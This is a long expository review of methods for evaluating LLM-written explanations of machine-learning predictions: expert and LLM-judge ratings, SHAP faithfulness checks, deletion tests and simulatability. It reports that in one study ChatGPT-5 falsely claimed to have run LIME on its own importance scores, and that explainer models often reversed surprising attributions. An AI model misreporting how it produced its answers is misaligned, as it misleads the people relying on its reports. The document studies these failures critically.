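In their optical-network study, Rezaei and colleagues had experts judge whether texts were correct, rather than report how much trust they felt. The details of the study show how much one can conclude from a figure like 97.5%.

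The researchers picked 40 of the explained model's predictions at random and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 explain each one twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a structured prompt. The plain prompt contained the SHAP values and a request for the reasons behind the prediction. The structured prompt added the interaction values, step-by-step instructions and a fixed format for the answer. Two senior researchers with long experience of explainable AI in optical networks judged the explanations separately, in random order and without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They marked whether each explanation was correct and whether it covered the most important points (its scope), and rated its usefulness from 0 to 5.

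| | Plain prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| Experts' agreement on correctness | 93% | 95% |
| Adequate scope | 88.8% | 95.0% |
| Experts' agreement on scope | 83% | 90% |
| Mean usefulness, out of 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 |

If each expert judged all 40 texts from each prompt, there were 80 verdicts per prompt. The scores of 97.5% and 96.3% then correspond to 78 and 77 verdicts of "correct", a difference of one verdict.

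The agreement figures are high because the experts passed nearly every text. On the same assumption, the structured prompt's texts received two verdicts of "incorrect", and the experts disagreed about two texts. For the plain prompt, both numbers are three. Every "incorrect" verdict must therefore have come from one expert while the other passed the text, so no text was rejected by both. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero.

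The verdicts may still be right, since DeepSeek-R1 may have made hardly any mistakes. Rezaei and colleagues cite an earlier study in which ChatGPT 3.5 reached only 65% correctness on the same kind of task, so the measure could once separate good explainer models from bad ones. Scores of 96% or 97% leave almost no room to do so. "Correct" here meant true to the SHAP output, so a high score means two specialists judged that the language model had put the attribution into words without distorting it.

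The other two gaps, in scope and usefulness, are larger. The gap in scope is about five verdicts out of 80. The usefulness ratings differ by 0.61 points, which the researchers report as a 12.2% improvement because 0.61 is 12.2% of the five-point maximum. These ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 or 1.5 for both prompts. With a mean of 4.38 on a scale that stops at 5, a spread that large is possible only if some ratings were 0 or 1. Rezaei and colleagues counted usefulness only for texts the expert had judged correct, so at least one expert found some texts correct but almost useless.

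It's also unclear why the structured prompt scored higher on usefulness. The researchers credit the interaction values and the structured design. But the prompt also included a request for practical advice on lowering the error rate, and readers may well find such advice useful whether or not it helps them understand the model.

The structured prompt also requires the explainer model to check the interaction values and revise its conclusion if a feature seems to lower the error rate in a way that contradicts domain expectations. This is sometimes the right thing to do, since an interaction between two features can account for an odd result. But the instruction applies only to conclusions that contradict expectations, so unsurprising conclusions don't get this check even when an interaction distorts them too.

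The additive pump formula has no interactions, and it predicts lower risk the longer a pump has gone without service. An explainer model following a similar rule would be told to revise the statement that the engineer most needs to see unchanged. The experts' verdicts suggest that the explanations rarely contradicted the SHAP values outright in the 40 optical cases. But an explanation that softened or hedged a surprising feature could still pass as correct, and a specialist with the same expectations might well find it more useful.

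### Whether people follow the advice

Researchers also measure acceptance through behavior, by counting how often an operator's decision agrees with the explained model's advice. A high rate means that operators act in line with the model, whatever they say about it in a questionnaire.

The rate at which operators follow a model's advice does not alone show whether they were right to follow it. Suppose a model advises engineers either to inspect or to leave running each of 100 pumps, and is right about 80 of them. One engineer follows the 80 correct recommendations and overrides the 20 wrong ones. Another follows 64 of the correct ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Both follow the advice 80% of the time, but the first makes 100 right decisions and the second only 68. Following a model's advice when it is wrong, as the second engineer did 16 times, is called overreliance.

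The acceptance rate does not show whether the explanation affected the decision. An engineer might have reached the same decision without any advice, or followed the model's score because the plant's rules require it. To isolate the explanation's effect, researchers need a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation, and ideally a record of what each person would have decided alone.

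None of the studies described so far in this section did this. Martens and colleagues came closest by asking participants to play a bank employee and decide on a loan from the narrative or the chart. The question had no established right answer, and the decision had no consequences.

### Operators and their stand-ins

The crowdworkers in these surveys did not operate plants, and the two experts in the optical study were researchers, although the texts were meant for network engineers. Such participants are sometimes easy to mistake for the operators they stand in for.

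*Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that answers questions about models for a robot arm that places screws. GPT-4o looks up the relevant facts in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about the tasks, models and data, and writes an answer. The paper compares ratings for two roles, workers and developers. The worker ratings vary more, and their ratings of whether the answer is a suitable length are lower for complex questions.

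But the same 20 people, all with professional experience in AI, rated eight answers as suited to a worker and eight as suited to a developer. There was no separate group of workers, so the results show what AI professionals think a worker would want. They may be right that workers dislike long answers, and a few interviews with factory workers could settle it. In the discussion, Bayer and colleagues refer to feedback from "worker participants", and a reader who skipped the methods would assume that these people worked with the robot.

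The team also checked that every answer was factually correct before anyone rated it, so that raters would judge only presentation and not facts they couldn't check. The ratings therefore apply only to vetted answers, while an operator using the live system would get unvetted ones. In separate stress tests, the researchers asked the system which of two tasks was easier. It picked one partly because the graph listed no models for it, treating this as a possible sign that the task was simple. The answer was well organised and easy to follow, so it would probably have scored well for structure.

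Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, visited industrial sites and tested a dashboard with 14 control-room operators, eight from mining and six from paper pulp production. The model forecast a key measure of the process some way ahead. The explanations displayed how much weight the model gave each sensor and included no text from a language model. For safety, the sessions took place in a room away from the controls.

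The researchers first asked the operators to describe aloud what they saw and to compare the different displays. They then ran a forward simulation, in which they covered the forecast with a piece of paper and the operator had to use the explanations to point to where the line would go. They measured satisfaction with interviews and a short questionnaire.

Only four of the 13 operators whose strategies the paper counts used the explanations to predict the hidden forecast. The others looked at the sensors they trust and judged where the process was heading, as they do at work. When one of them got the forecast right, it was evidence that the operator knew the plant. Brorsson and colleagues recommend including cases where the model's forecast was wrong, so that someone who correctly predicts the process will give a different answer from the model's.

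Crowdworkers could hardly have produced this result, because they have no routine of their own to fall back on. They also could not have found the dashboard's main fault, which was that it lacked sensors the miners normally rely on. All eight miners struggled to find the right information during the simulation, and they identified the missing sensors after several follow-up questions.

In a companion paper on the same 14 operators, Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report what the interviews revealed:

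- Most operators thought the model adjusted the important features itself to improve results, when it could only forecast.
- Operators who knew less about AI commonly took an important feature to be a cause, and so could not see why the pulp's quality measure was important for forecasting that same measure.
- Some read the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as limits within which the process should stay.

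An operator with any of these beliefs could sincerely agree that the dashboard was clear. The researchers found the misunderstandings because they let people talk before explaining the screen.

Zhang and colleagues also report that a few operators said they would trust the model less if its forecasts did not match what happened afterwards. This kind of trust depends on a track record, which people taking a one-off survey have not seen. Zhang and colleagues add that trust grows when an explanation features the variables that operators consider essential, even if the model does not rely on them. This is plausible as a description of how people react, but designers who took it as advice would be raising acceptance by making explanations less faithful to the model.

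### Language models as raters

Testing explanations with fourteen operators required site visits, a separate room and two facilitators per session. A language model can rate thousands of explanations without any of these, and several groups now use LLM judges instead of people.

Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-ARENA*, had GPT-5.4 rate the output of five explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. A line at the start of the prompt gave GPT-5.4 one of four roles: machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager, or end user with no technical background. This produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings. GPT-5.4 generally gave the lowest marks in the end-user role.

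To check these ratings against people's, the researchers asked 48 Prolific participants to rate explanations of one case, a prediction of whether a telephone customer would leave. They compared the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings of four text-only explanations on eight qualities, which gave 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.69, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call a strong association.

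Some of that figure probably comes from agreement on easy matters. If people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations high for clarity and low for revealing the model's inner workings, the 32 pairs will correlate even if the two disagree about which explanation is best. Choosing between explanations requires agreement within each quality, and there the correlation varies widely, with 1.0 for simplicity, 0.39 for clarity, 0.20 for trust calibration and −0.89 for actionability (how much an explanation helps with the next step). On actionability, GPT-5.4 gave its highest ratings to roughly the explanations that people rated lowest. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because each rests on only four explanations, which makes the high correlations as uncertain as the low ones. The comparison also averaged over all four roles, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 playing a manager rates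 explanations as a manager would.

GPT-5.4 also scored faithfulness, although its prompt gave it no means of running the explained model. The prompt did identify the explanation method and the type of model. The method accounted for 87% of the variation in faithfulness scores, and SHAP scored highest. The scores had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of a test that removes the supposedly important features and measures how much the model's output changes.

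Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 14 LLM judges and 216 people, in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026). The model being explained recommends films by following a path through a network of facts, for instance from a film the user has watched to its genre, and from there to another film. A language model wrote explanations from 18 prompts. Some prompts contained the path, some the user's viewing history, and some neither.

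People rated explanations from five of the prompts. They gave the highest average rating, 3.63 out of 5, to explanations from a prompt that contained neither the path nor the viewing history. With that prompt, the language model could not have known why the recommender had chosen the film, and when it lacked the user's preferences it made some up. People gave the lowest average rating, 3.12, to explanations from the only one of the five prompts that contained the path. The LLM judges also rated that prompt lowest, at 2.61, but their highest rating went to a prompt that contained the viewing history and not the path.

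Length may explain part of this. The explanations written from the path alone averaged about 28 words in a single sentence. Among the explanations rated by both people and LLM judges, longer texts scored higher with both (correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for the judges). Harder-to-read texts also scored higher with both, especially with the judges. A dense paragraph is usually a drawback for an operator handling an alarm, but someone rating many texts in a row may take it as a sign of effort.

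People gave their highest ratings, 3.78 on average, to the statement that the explanation would help them identify wrong recommendations. The LLM judges' ratings for it averaged below 3. Wardatzky and colleagues conclude that neither people nor language models reliably detect nonfactual content, and advise checking the facts separately.

### Choosing a judge for its agreement with people

Since LLM judges differ from people and from each other, researchers often calibrate them against a small set of human ratings. *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* describes one such procedure, HuGLEN, for the same optical-network task. Four experts rated 40 texts by DeepSeek-R1, and eight candidate judges rated the same texts. For correctness and scope, the researchers counted how often a judge's verdict matched the experts'. For usefulness, they used the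 standard deviation of the paired ratings, rescaled so that a higher figure meant closer agreement. Prometheus-7B, a small language model built for evaluation, agreed most closely with the experts on all three criteria. It then scored 700 texts that no person rated, 100 from each of seven explainer models.

The procedure saves a great deal of work and is more careful than adopting a judge with no human check. But when nearly all the texts are good, a judge can agree closely with experts on correctness and still be unable to find errors. The two experts in the earlier optical study called 97.5% of the structured-prompt texts correct. If the four experts here were similarly satisfied, a judge that answered "correct" every time would match them about 97% of the time.

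Prometheus-7B gave nearly perfect and very similar marks for correctness and scope to most of the seven explainer models, which range from 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The task may be easy enough for most of them, or the judge may have been unable to distinguish their quality, since the researchers had calibrated it only on texts from the largest model. The researchers report giving the judges task descriptions and the texts. Unless those descriptions included the SHAP values for each case, the judges had nothing to check the texts against and could assess only how plausible they sounded.

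With correctness and scope almost level, usefulness decided most of the quality ranking. HuGLEN's quality index is the plain average of the three scores, with usefulness first divided by 5:

quality = (correctness + scope + usefulness / 5) / 3

One extra point of usefulness adds 0.2 to the sum in brackets, as much as a rise of 20 percentage points in correctness. An explainer model could therefore get one more text in five wrong and keep its rank if the judge rated its writing one point more useful. The researchers let users change the weights, and an operator of critical equipment would have good reason to give correctness more weight.

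More seriously, choosing a judge this way can favor one that repeats the experts' mistakes. Suppose that 4 of the 40 calibration texts reverse the sign of an important feature, as the wear narrative does, and that the reversals sound so sensible that the experts catch only one. A judge that misses the same three reversals agrees with the experts on all 40 texts. A judge that checks every sign against the SHAP values and catches all four agrees on only 37, or 92.5%. The procedure selects the first judge and rejects the second, even though the second disagrees with the experts only where they are wrong.

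Calibrating an LLM judge to an average rating also discards the differences between raters, which can be large. In the film study, people who rated the same explanations agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. A judge that matches the average of such ratings may agree with almost none of the raters. If one network engineer finds a text useful and another finds it baffling, a middling score reflects neither opinion and hides a disagreement that might have been the first sign of an error in the text.

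## How faithfulness to the explained model is tested

A narrative can match its attribution and still misdescribe the explained model, so it needs two kinds of test. A checker compares the text with the table of SHAP values to catch a misreported attribution. Someone also has to change the explained model's inputs and see what happens to its output, to catch an attribution that is itself misleading.

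### Comparing the text with the attribution

*How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) automates this comparison with a second language model, the extractor. It reads the finished narrative and a list of the features, but not the SHAP values. For each feature in the narrative, it returns the stated value, the sign (whether the text describes the feature as raising or lowering the prediction) and the importance rank. A short program then compares these items with the table given to the explainer model. Because the extractor never receives the right answers, they can't influence how it reads an ambiguous sentence.

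The same formula gives value accuracy, sign accuracy and rank accuracy:

accuracy = Σ δ(xⱼ, xⱼ*) / (n − m)

Here xⱼ is the item extracted for feature j, and xⱼ* is the correct item. The term δ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. There are n features, and the text doesn't state the item for m of them, so the sum covers only the items the text states.

Suppose an explainer model writes this about the pump:

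> The risk of failure is 25%. The temperature of 70 degrees matters most. The 1,500 hours since the last service also raise the risk, and the vibration of 3 mm/s raises it less.

| | Value (text / data) | Sign (text / SHAP) | Rank (text / SHAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 70 / 70 | + / + | 1 / 2 |
| Hours since service | 1,500 / 1,500 | + / − | 2 / 1 |
| Vibration | 3 / 3 | + / + | 3 / 3 |
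| Accuracy | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The reversed sign is the error most likely to mislead an engineer, but it lowers the sign score by only a third. Swapping temperature and service is a single mistake, but it lowers the rank score by two thirds because it puts two features in the wrong place. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues advise caution with rank accuracy for this reason and suggest alternatives such as Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of features are in the right order. In this example, two of the three pairs are in the right order.

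Leaving out a feature can improve the scores. If the narrative didn't mention the service gap, its sign accuracy would rise to 2/2. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore also record whether each top feature appears in the text.

Papers also differ in how they treat values that the text doesn't state. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct. A text that describes temperature and vibration only as "high" and gets the hours wrong has a value accuracy of 0/1 by the formula above but 2/3 by He and Martens's version. Value accuracies from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

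All of these scores depend on the extractor reading the narratives correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, so that practically every text misreported the original table. With GPT-4o as the extractor, the check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives the team wrote by hand, and seven of those eight did contain a mistake or were too vague to determine a feature's rank or sign. The shuffled narratives were an easy test because shuffling usually makes several features wrong, and the check had to find only one error to flag a text. A narrative with a single reversed sign would be harder to catch.

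Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. Only one error was a wrong sign, out of roughly 300 signs. He and Martens found that extractors sometimes reported errors in faithful narratives, for example when the wording left it unclear which feature mattered more. They had five language models extract the items independently and took the majority answer. They did not look for unfaithful narratives that had passed, because checking so many texts by hand was impractical. These cases are more worrying for an operator, who gets no warning about them.

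None of the three accuracy scores covers the reasons a language model adds, such as "because worn seals leak". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to score these additions by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Unreasonable statements usually had higher perplexity when tested on their own. But perplexity did not reliably rise in narratives written from falsified attributions, and He and Martens dropped the measure after a pilot gave uninformative results. Even a reliable version would measure plausibility, so the literal narrative would probably score poorly.

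### Removing what the explanation names

If an explanation names the features that drove a prediction, removing them should change the prediction. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, set out two such deletion tests. Let R be the set of features the explanation names, and s(x) the explained model's score for input x, with higher scores meaning stronger support for the decision being explained:

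comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the decision loses support when the named features are removed, and low sufficiency, meaning those features alone support the decision almost as well as the full input does.

Both tests were first used on text, where the tester can delete words. A pump always has a temperature, so the tester instead replaces the temperature with a reference value such as the average. The plant leaves this pump running because its risk, 25%, is below 35%, so support for the decision is 1 minus the risk, or 0.75.

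| Feature the explanation names | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hours since service | 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20 | 0.75 − 0.90 = −0.15 |
| Temperature | 0.75 − 0.85 = −0.10 | 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 |

The hours score better on both tests, as they should. But these tests, like a ranking, ignore the direction of an effect, so the wear narrative passes along with the literal one. A tester who also records the direction of the change can tell the two apart. Resetting the hours to average raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.45, which contradicts a text saying that the long gap raised it.

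The two tests can also rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose another model adds 0.6 to the risk if either the temperature or the vibration is high, and 0.3 if the pump is old. An old, hot, vibrating pump gets a risk of 0.9, which triggers an inspection. An explanation that names only the temperature scores 0 on comprehensiveness, because the vibration alone still adds the 0.6. One that names only the age gets the better score, 0.3. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the temperature explanation scores 0.3 and the age explanation 0.6.

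Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for these two tests and a third, which checks how well the attribution's numbers predict changes in the score. They argue that neither ranking is a measurement error. "The temperature was high" can mean that a cooler pump would have avoided the inspection, or that heat was enough to cause it. The right test depends on which claim the explanation is meant to make, which is rarely clear from a narrative.

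Replacing values can also create an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the explained model's training data. The model's output may then change because the input is strange, even if the replaced feature didn't matter to the original prediction.

*From Scoring to Explanations* is a good example of a deletion test in use. In it, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate the quality of teachers' feedback from lesson transcripts. They took the ten sentences that an explanation ranked as most influential, removed them one at a time, and recorded the change at each step:

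Δᵢ = f(x without the top i − 1 sentences) − f(x without the top i sentences)

Removing sentences chosen by SHAP typically shifted the ratings more than removing sentences chosen by language models. This held to some extent even when the researchers used one model's explanation to delete text from another model's input. The test favors SHAP, which also works by measuring how the output changes when parts of the input are missing. Still, if removing the sentences an explanation lists barely changes the rating, the explanation is a poor account of what drove it.

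### Counting how often the decision changes

Many operators care less about small movements in a score than about whether the decision would have been different. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study from the bank BNY, score each factor by repeated trials:

necessity = share of trials in which the decision changes when only this factor changes

sufficiency = share of trials in which the decision stays the same when this factor remains and the other changeable information is gone

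Higher is better on both scores, unlike in the deletion test that is also called sufficiency. Language models need repeated trials because they can give different answers to the same question. A fixed formula needs only one trial, so each of its scores is 0 or 1.

For the pump, setting the hours back to average raises the risk to 45% and triggers an inspection, so the hours have a necessity of 1. Temperature and vibration have a necessity of 0, because setting either back to average lowers the risk. The hours also have a sufficiency of 1. So does vibration, even though it raises the risk, because with the other readings at average the risk is exactly 35%, and the plant inspects only above that. An average pump would be left running anyway, so a factor can count as sufficient for a decision merely by not changing the default.

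### Predicting the model from the explanation

Simulatability tests the narrative directly against the explained model, without using the attribution as a standard. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, define it as the gain in a reader's ability to predict the model's output:

simulatability = prediction score with the explanation − prediction score without it

Suppose an engineer predicts whether the model will rate each of ten other pumps above or below average. If the engineer gets six right without help, eight after reading the literal narrative and four after reading the wear narrative, the narratives have simulatabilities of +0.2 and −0.2. These scores depend heavily on the choice of pumps. If the ten differed only in temperature, the two narratives would probably score the same, since both correctly describe heat as raising the risk.

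Hong and Roth tested explanations of three small language models that answer questions about a passage, using GPT-5-mini as the reader. GPT-5-mini saw one question and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Across 1,204 pairs of questions, a fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence in full raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the top-ranked evidence as more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. GPT-4o-mini had to be concise, so it may have left out some useful detail. A narrative that reads better than the attribution behind it may therefore give the reader less information about the model.

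A gain in simulatability doesn't always come from information about the model. The largest gains, of 18 to 24 points, came from step-by-step reasoning that the explained models had written before answering. But the reasoning written by one of them, Llama, also improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of the other two models by 18 points on average, compared with 24 points for Llama itself. Much of the gain must have come from help with understanding the passage, which was the same for all three models. Similarly, an operator could get better at predicting a fault detector by reading a good general introduction to pumps that doesn't mention the detector.

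### The limits of SHAP values

One weakness of SHAP values is that they depend on the reference used for comparison. Against the average pump, with 500 hours since service, this pump's 1,500 hours contribute −0.20. Against a reference pump with 2,000 hours, the contribution is −0.0002 × (1,500 − 2,000) = +0.10. The explained model is the same in both cases, and both calculations are correct. But a narrative written from the new attribution could state that the hours since service raised the risk, and it would be scored as correct on the sign. An engineer would take this to mean that going longer without service raises the model's predicted risk, when it actually lowers it.

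Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference for explaining a rejection should be an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain where the application fell short. They examine a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who allowed for such a reference but illustrated the method with a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that contributions can add up exactly to the difference in score even when the reference is inappropriate.

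Interactions between features cause a different problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect evenly, giving each feature 2 points, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either interacting feature would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed feature. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

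Ranking features by the effect of changing each one alone would work in this case but fail in others. If either of two bad features is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither any importance.

Correlated features add to the uncertainty, as the motor current example showed. Using a fixed reference keeps unused features from being assigned a contribution, but it requires running the model on mixtures of two cases, such as the applicant's income with the reference's debts, which may resemble no real applicant. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* reduces this problem by replacing related fields together in blocks, but it doesn't check combinations across blocks. A block's contribution also doesn't show which field the explanation should name. For example, a large contribution from revolving credit could reflect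 heavy use, a high balance or a low limit.

Attribution methods also differ in what they measure, so they can disagree even about a model as simple as the pump formula. Here are three reasonable calculations:

| Calculation | Temperature | Vibration | Hours since service | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight alone | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.0002 | Vibration |
| Weight × value | 0.70 | 0.15 | −0.30 | Temperature |
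| Weight × distance from average (SHAP) | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.20 | Hours since service |

Each row measures something different. The weight alone is the effect of one more unit, so its size depends on whether the plant measures time in hours or months. Weight times value compares the pump with one whose readings are all zero. Only the SHAP row compares it with a typical pump, which is the comparison closest to what the engineer wants to know. But a narrative written from any of the three could perfectly match the attribution it was based on.

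Different models of the same data can also have different SHAP values. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula and trained several kinds of model on them, all with low error. Credit utilisation mattered slightly more on average than past delinquencies in the true formula (25 points against 24), but less in one neural network (22.6 against 25.4). Li takes this as evidence that no single explanation can be trusted. But faithfulness in Li's paper means agreement with the true relationships in the data. The SHAP values may have described each network correctly, since models with similar accuracy can use their inputs differently. The experiment is a better argument against treating SHAP values as facts about borrowers than against using them to describe one model.

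People who control a model or its explanation method can also manipulate attributions to hide what the model relies on.

### Combining the two error rates

Simple arithmetic shows how errors in the text and errors in the attribution combine for the sign of a feature's effect. Suppose the text matches the SHAP sign in 98.6% of cases, the average for the best explainer model that Van den Bulck and colleagues tested, and the SHAP sign matches the explained model's true direction in 90% of cases. The 90% is an assumption for illustration, and the real figure will depend on the model, the reference and what counts as the true direction.

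Let a be the share of cases in which the text contradicts SHAP, b the share in which SHAP contradicts the model, and c the share in which both happen. A sign has only two possible values, so when both happen the errors cancel and the text is right by accident. The text therefore matches the model in this share of cases:

match = 1 − a − b + 2c

Here the text contradicts SHAP in 1.4% of cases (a), and SHAP is wrong about the model in 10% (b). If the two errors never occur in the same case (c is zero), the text matches the model in 88.6% of cases. If the text contradicts SHAP only where SHAP is wrong (c is 1.4%), the text matches the model in 91.4% of cases. If the errors are independent, the match is about 88.9%.

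A score of 98.6% for faithfulness to the attribution is therefore compatible with more than one wrong sign in ten. Perfect faithfulness to the attribution would bring the match to exactly 90%, so only a better attribution could remove most of the remaining error. The upper figure is too optimistic because it assumes the language model departs from the attribution only when the attribution is wrong, and the language model can't run the explained model to find out when that is. If it changes signs that look odd, it will also change correct ones like the pump's.

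### Models that explain their own answers

Tests with changed inputs suggest that language models often name the wrong reasons when they explain their own decisions. Pawar and colleagues tested eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, counting GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort as four models. The models matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisers, and separately rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5. Each time, they also ranked the three factors they said had influenced them most. The instructions told them to consider whether changing a factor would change the outcome and whether that factor alone would determine it, which is close to what the researchers then measured.

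| | Advisers, necessity | Advisers, sufficiency | Prompts, necessity | Prompts, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between stated order and measured score | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| A stronger factor left uncited | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The correlations are positive but far below 1, so the stated order is only partly informative. The figures of about 58% probably make the adviser explanations look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers compared the weakest of three cited factors with the strongest of fifteen uncited ones, and each score came from only three trials, so some uncited factors will have scored higher by chance. Still, the three strongest uncited factors had an average necessity of 0.56, compared with 0.58 for the three cited ones, so a reader of the explanation would have missed factors about as influential as those it named. The prompts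 contained only three or four risk factors each, which left little to omit.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) compared self-explanations with methods that query the model from outside. In entity resolution, a model decides whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did this on ten datasets and scored each field's importance.

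The researchers then removed more and more of the highest-scoring fields and plotted how the model's accuracy fell. A smaller area under the curve is better because it means the named fields mattered. Self-explanations scored between 0.15 and 0.32, while the outside methods stayed below 0.1.

The models also proposed changes to a record that should reverse their own decision. When the researchers changed whole fields as proposed and asked the models again, the decision reversed in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for the outside methods. One of those methods reached 100% everywhere, but this was almost guaranteed because it alters the record until the decision flips.

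Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their importance scores. ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME and gave the formula, though it sometimes described the numbers as placeholders. None of the models had run such an algorithm. Claude more accurately described using a rule of thumb and said it had not run the full method. The outside methods query the language model many times for each explanation. The team found that using the self-explanations to decide which fields to test first gave nearly the same quality with much less computation.

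Some researchers doubt that tests with changed inputs suit language models at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model's answer can change between identical runs or because of a missing comma. It can also stay the same after the relevant words are removed, because the model falls back on general knowledge. These problems are much smaller for the explained models that operators usually deal with. A trained fault predictor normally returns the same risk for the same readings, and it can't use general knowledge about pumps to fill in a missing temperature. It also takes little compute to run, so a plant could test a narrative's claims on the predictor before showing the text to an engineer.

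## Where the language model's account departs from the explained model

When a language model misreports the sign of an attribution, it usually turns a surprising contribution into an expected one. Some narratives also contain reasons or measurements that are not in the prompt. The most detailed evidence comes from Van den Bulck and colleagues at the University of Antwerp, who traced such errors to the feature values that triggered them.

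### Four hundred unfavourable decisions

The researchers trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on each of four public datasets, then sampled 100 unfavourable decisions per dataset. Only the loan refusals resemble a normal use of such predictions, and the other decisions are hypothetical.

| People in the data | What the forest predicts | Decision | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
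| German loan applicants | Bad credit risk | Loan refused | 25% |
| Saudi employees | Leaving the company | Promotion refused | 40% |
| Portuguese pupils | Failing the final year | Remedial classes | 10% |
| US law students | Failing the bar exam | Law school place refused | 50% |

Five language models each wrote a narrative of up to 250 words for every decision, using the three largest SHAP values and the profile of the person concerned. They wrote for that person rather than for an operator, but putting an attribution into words is the same task.

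The forests never used protected attributes such as sex, age, race or health, but the researchers gave the language models different versions of the prompt. One version listed the person's true attributes, another left them out, and a third changed the value of one.

A sixth language model, Grok 4.20, extracted the statements from each narrative, and the team rechecked the extractions behind every significant difference between social groups. The table shows the results for prompts that listed the true attributes. Prices are per million output tokens (word fragments).

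| Explainer model | Price | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7.50 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | $4.00 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | $0.75 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | $0.10 | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.30 | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the sign errors, the language model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 14B, did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable features, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%.

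Together, these figures suggest about 40% of the features in the prompts were favourable. An explainer model that described every feature as counting against the person would therefore get about 60% of the signs right. GPT-4o-mini's 71% is only about 11 percentage points higher.

### Contributions that sound wrong

In the loan data, 43% of the sign errors involved three values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labeled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

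In one narrative, Claude keeps a surprising sign and tells the applicant that the "critical" history did not count against the application, because over 40% of approved borrowers have the same label. The prompt contained that comparison, which gave Claude a sensible way to present the odd fact without changing it.

GPT-4o-mini made its most consistent error with the Saudi employees. Having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted risk of leaving in every case, but GPT-4o-mini reversed the direction of this effect in 37 of 39 narratives. Its stated reason was that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The forest had learned a different pattern from this dataset, though that reasoning may well be true of employees in general.

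General expectations also affected the order of importance. In the loan narratives, GPT-4o-mini put the checking account first whatever its SHAP rank.

These cases don't prove that the surprising sign causes the error, since the same features might be hard to describe for other reasons. A 2024 experiment by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues comes closer to showing that it does. They took attributions for predictions about footballers' awards, credit and school results, flipped every sign and reversed the order of importance, but left the feature values and descriptions unchanged. Four language models then wrote narratives from the altered tables.

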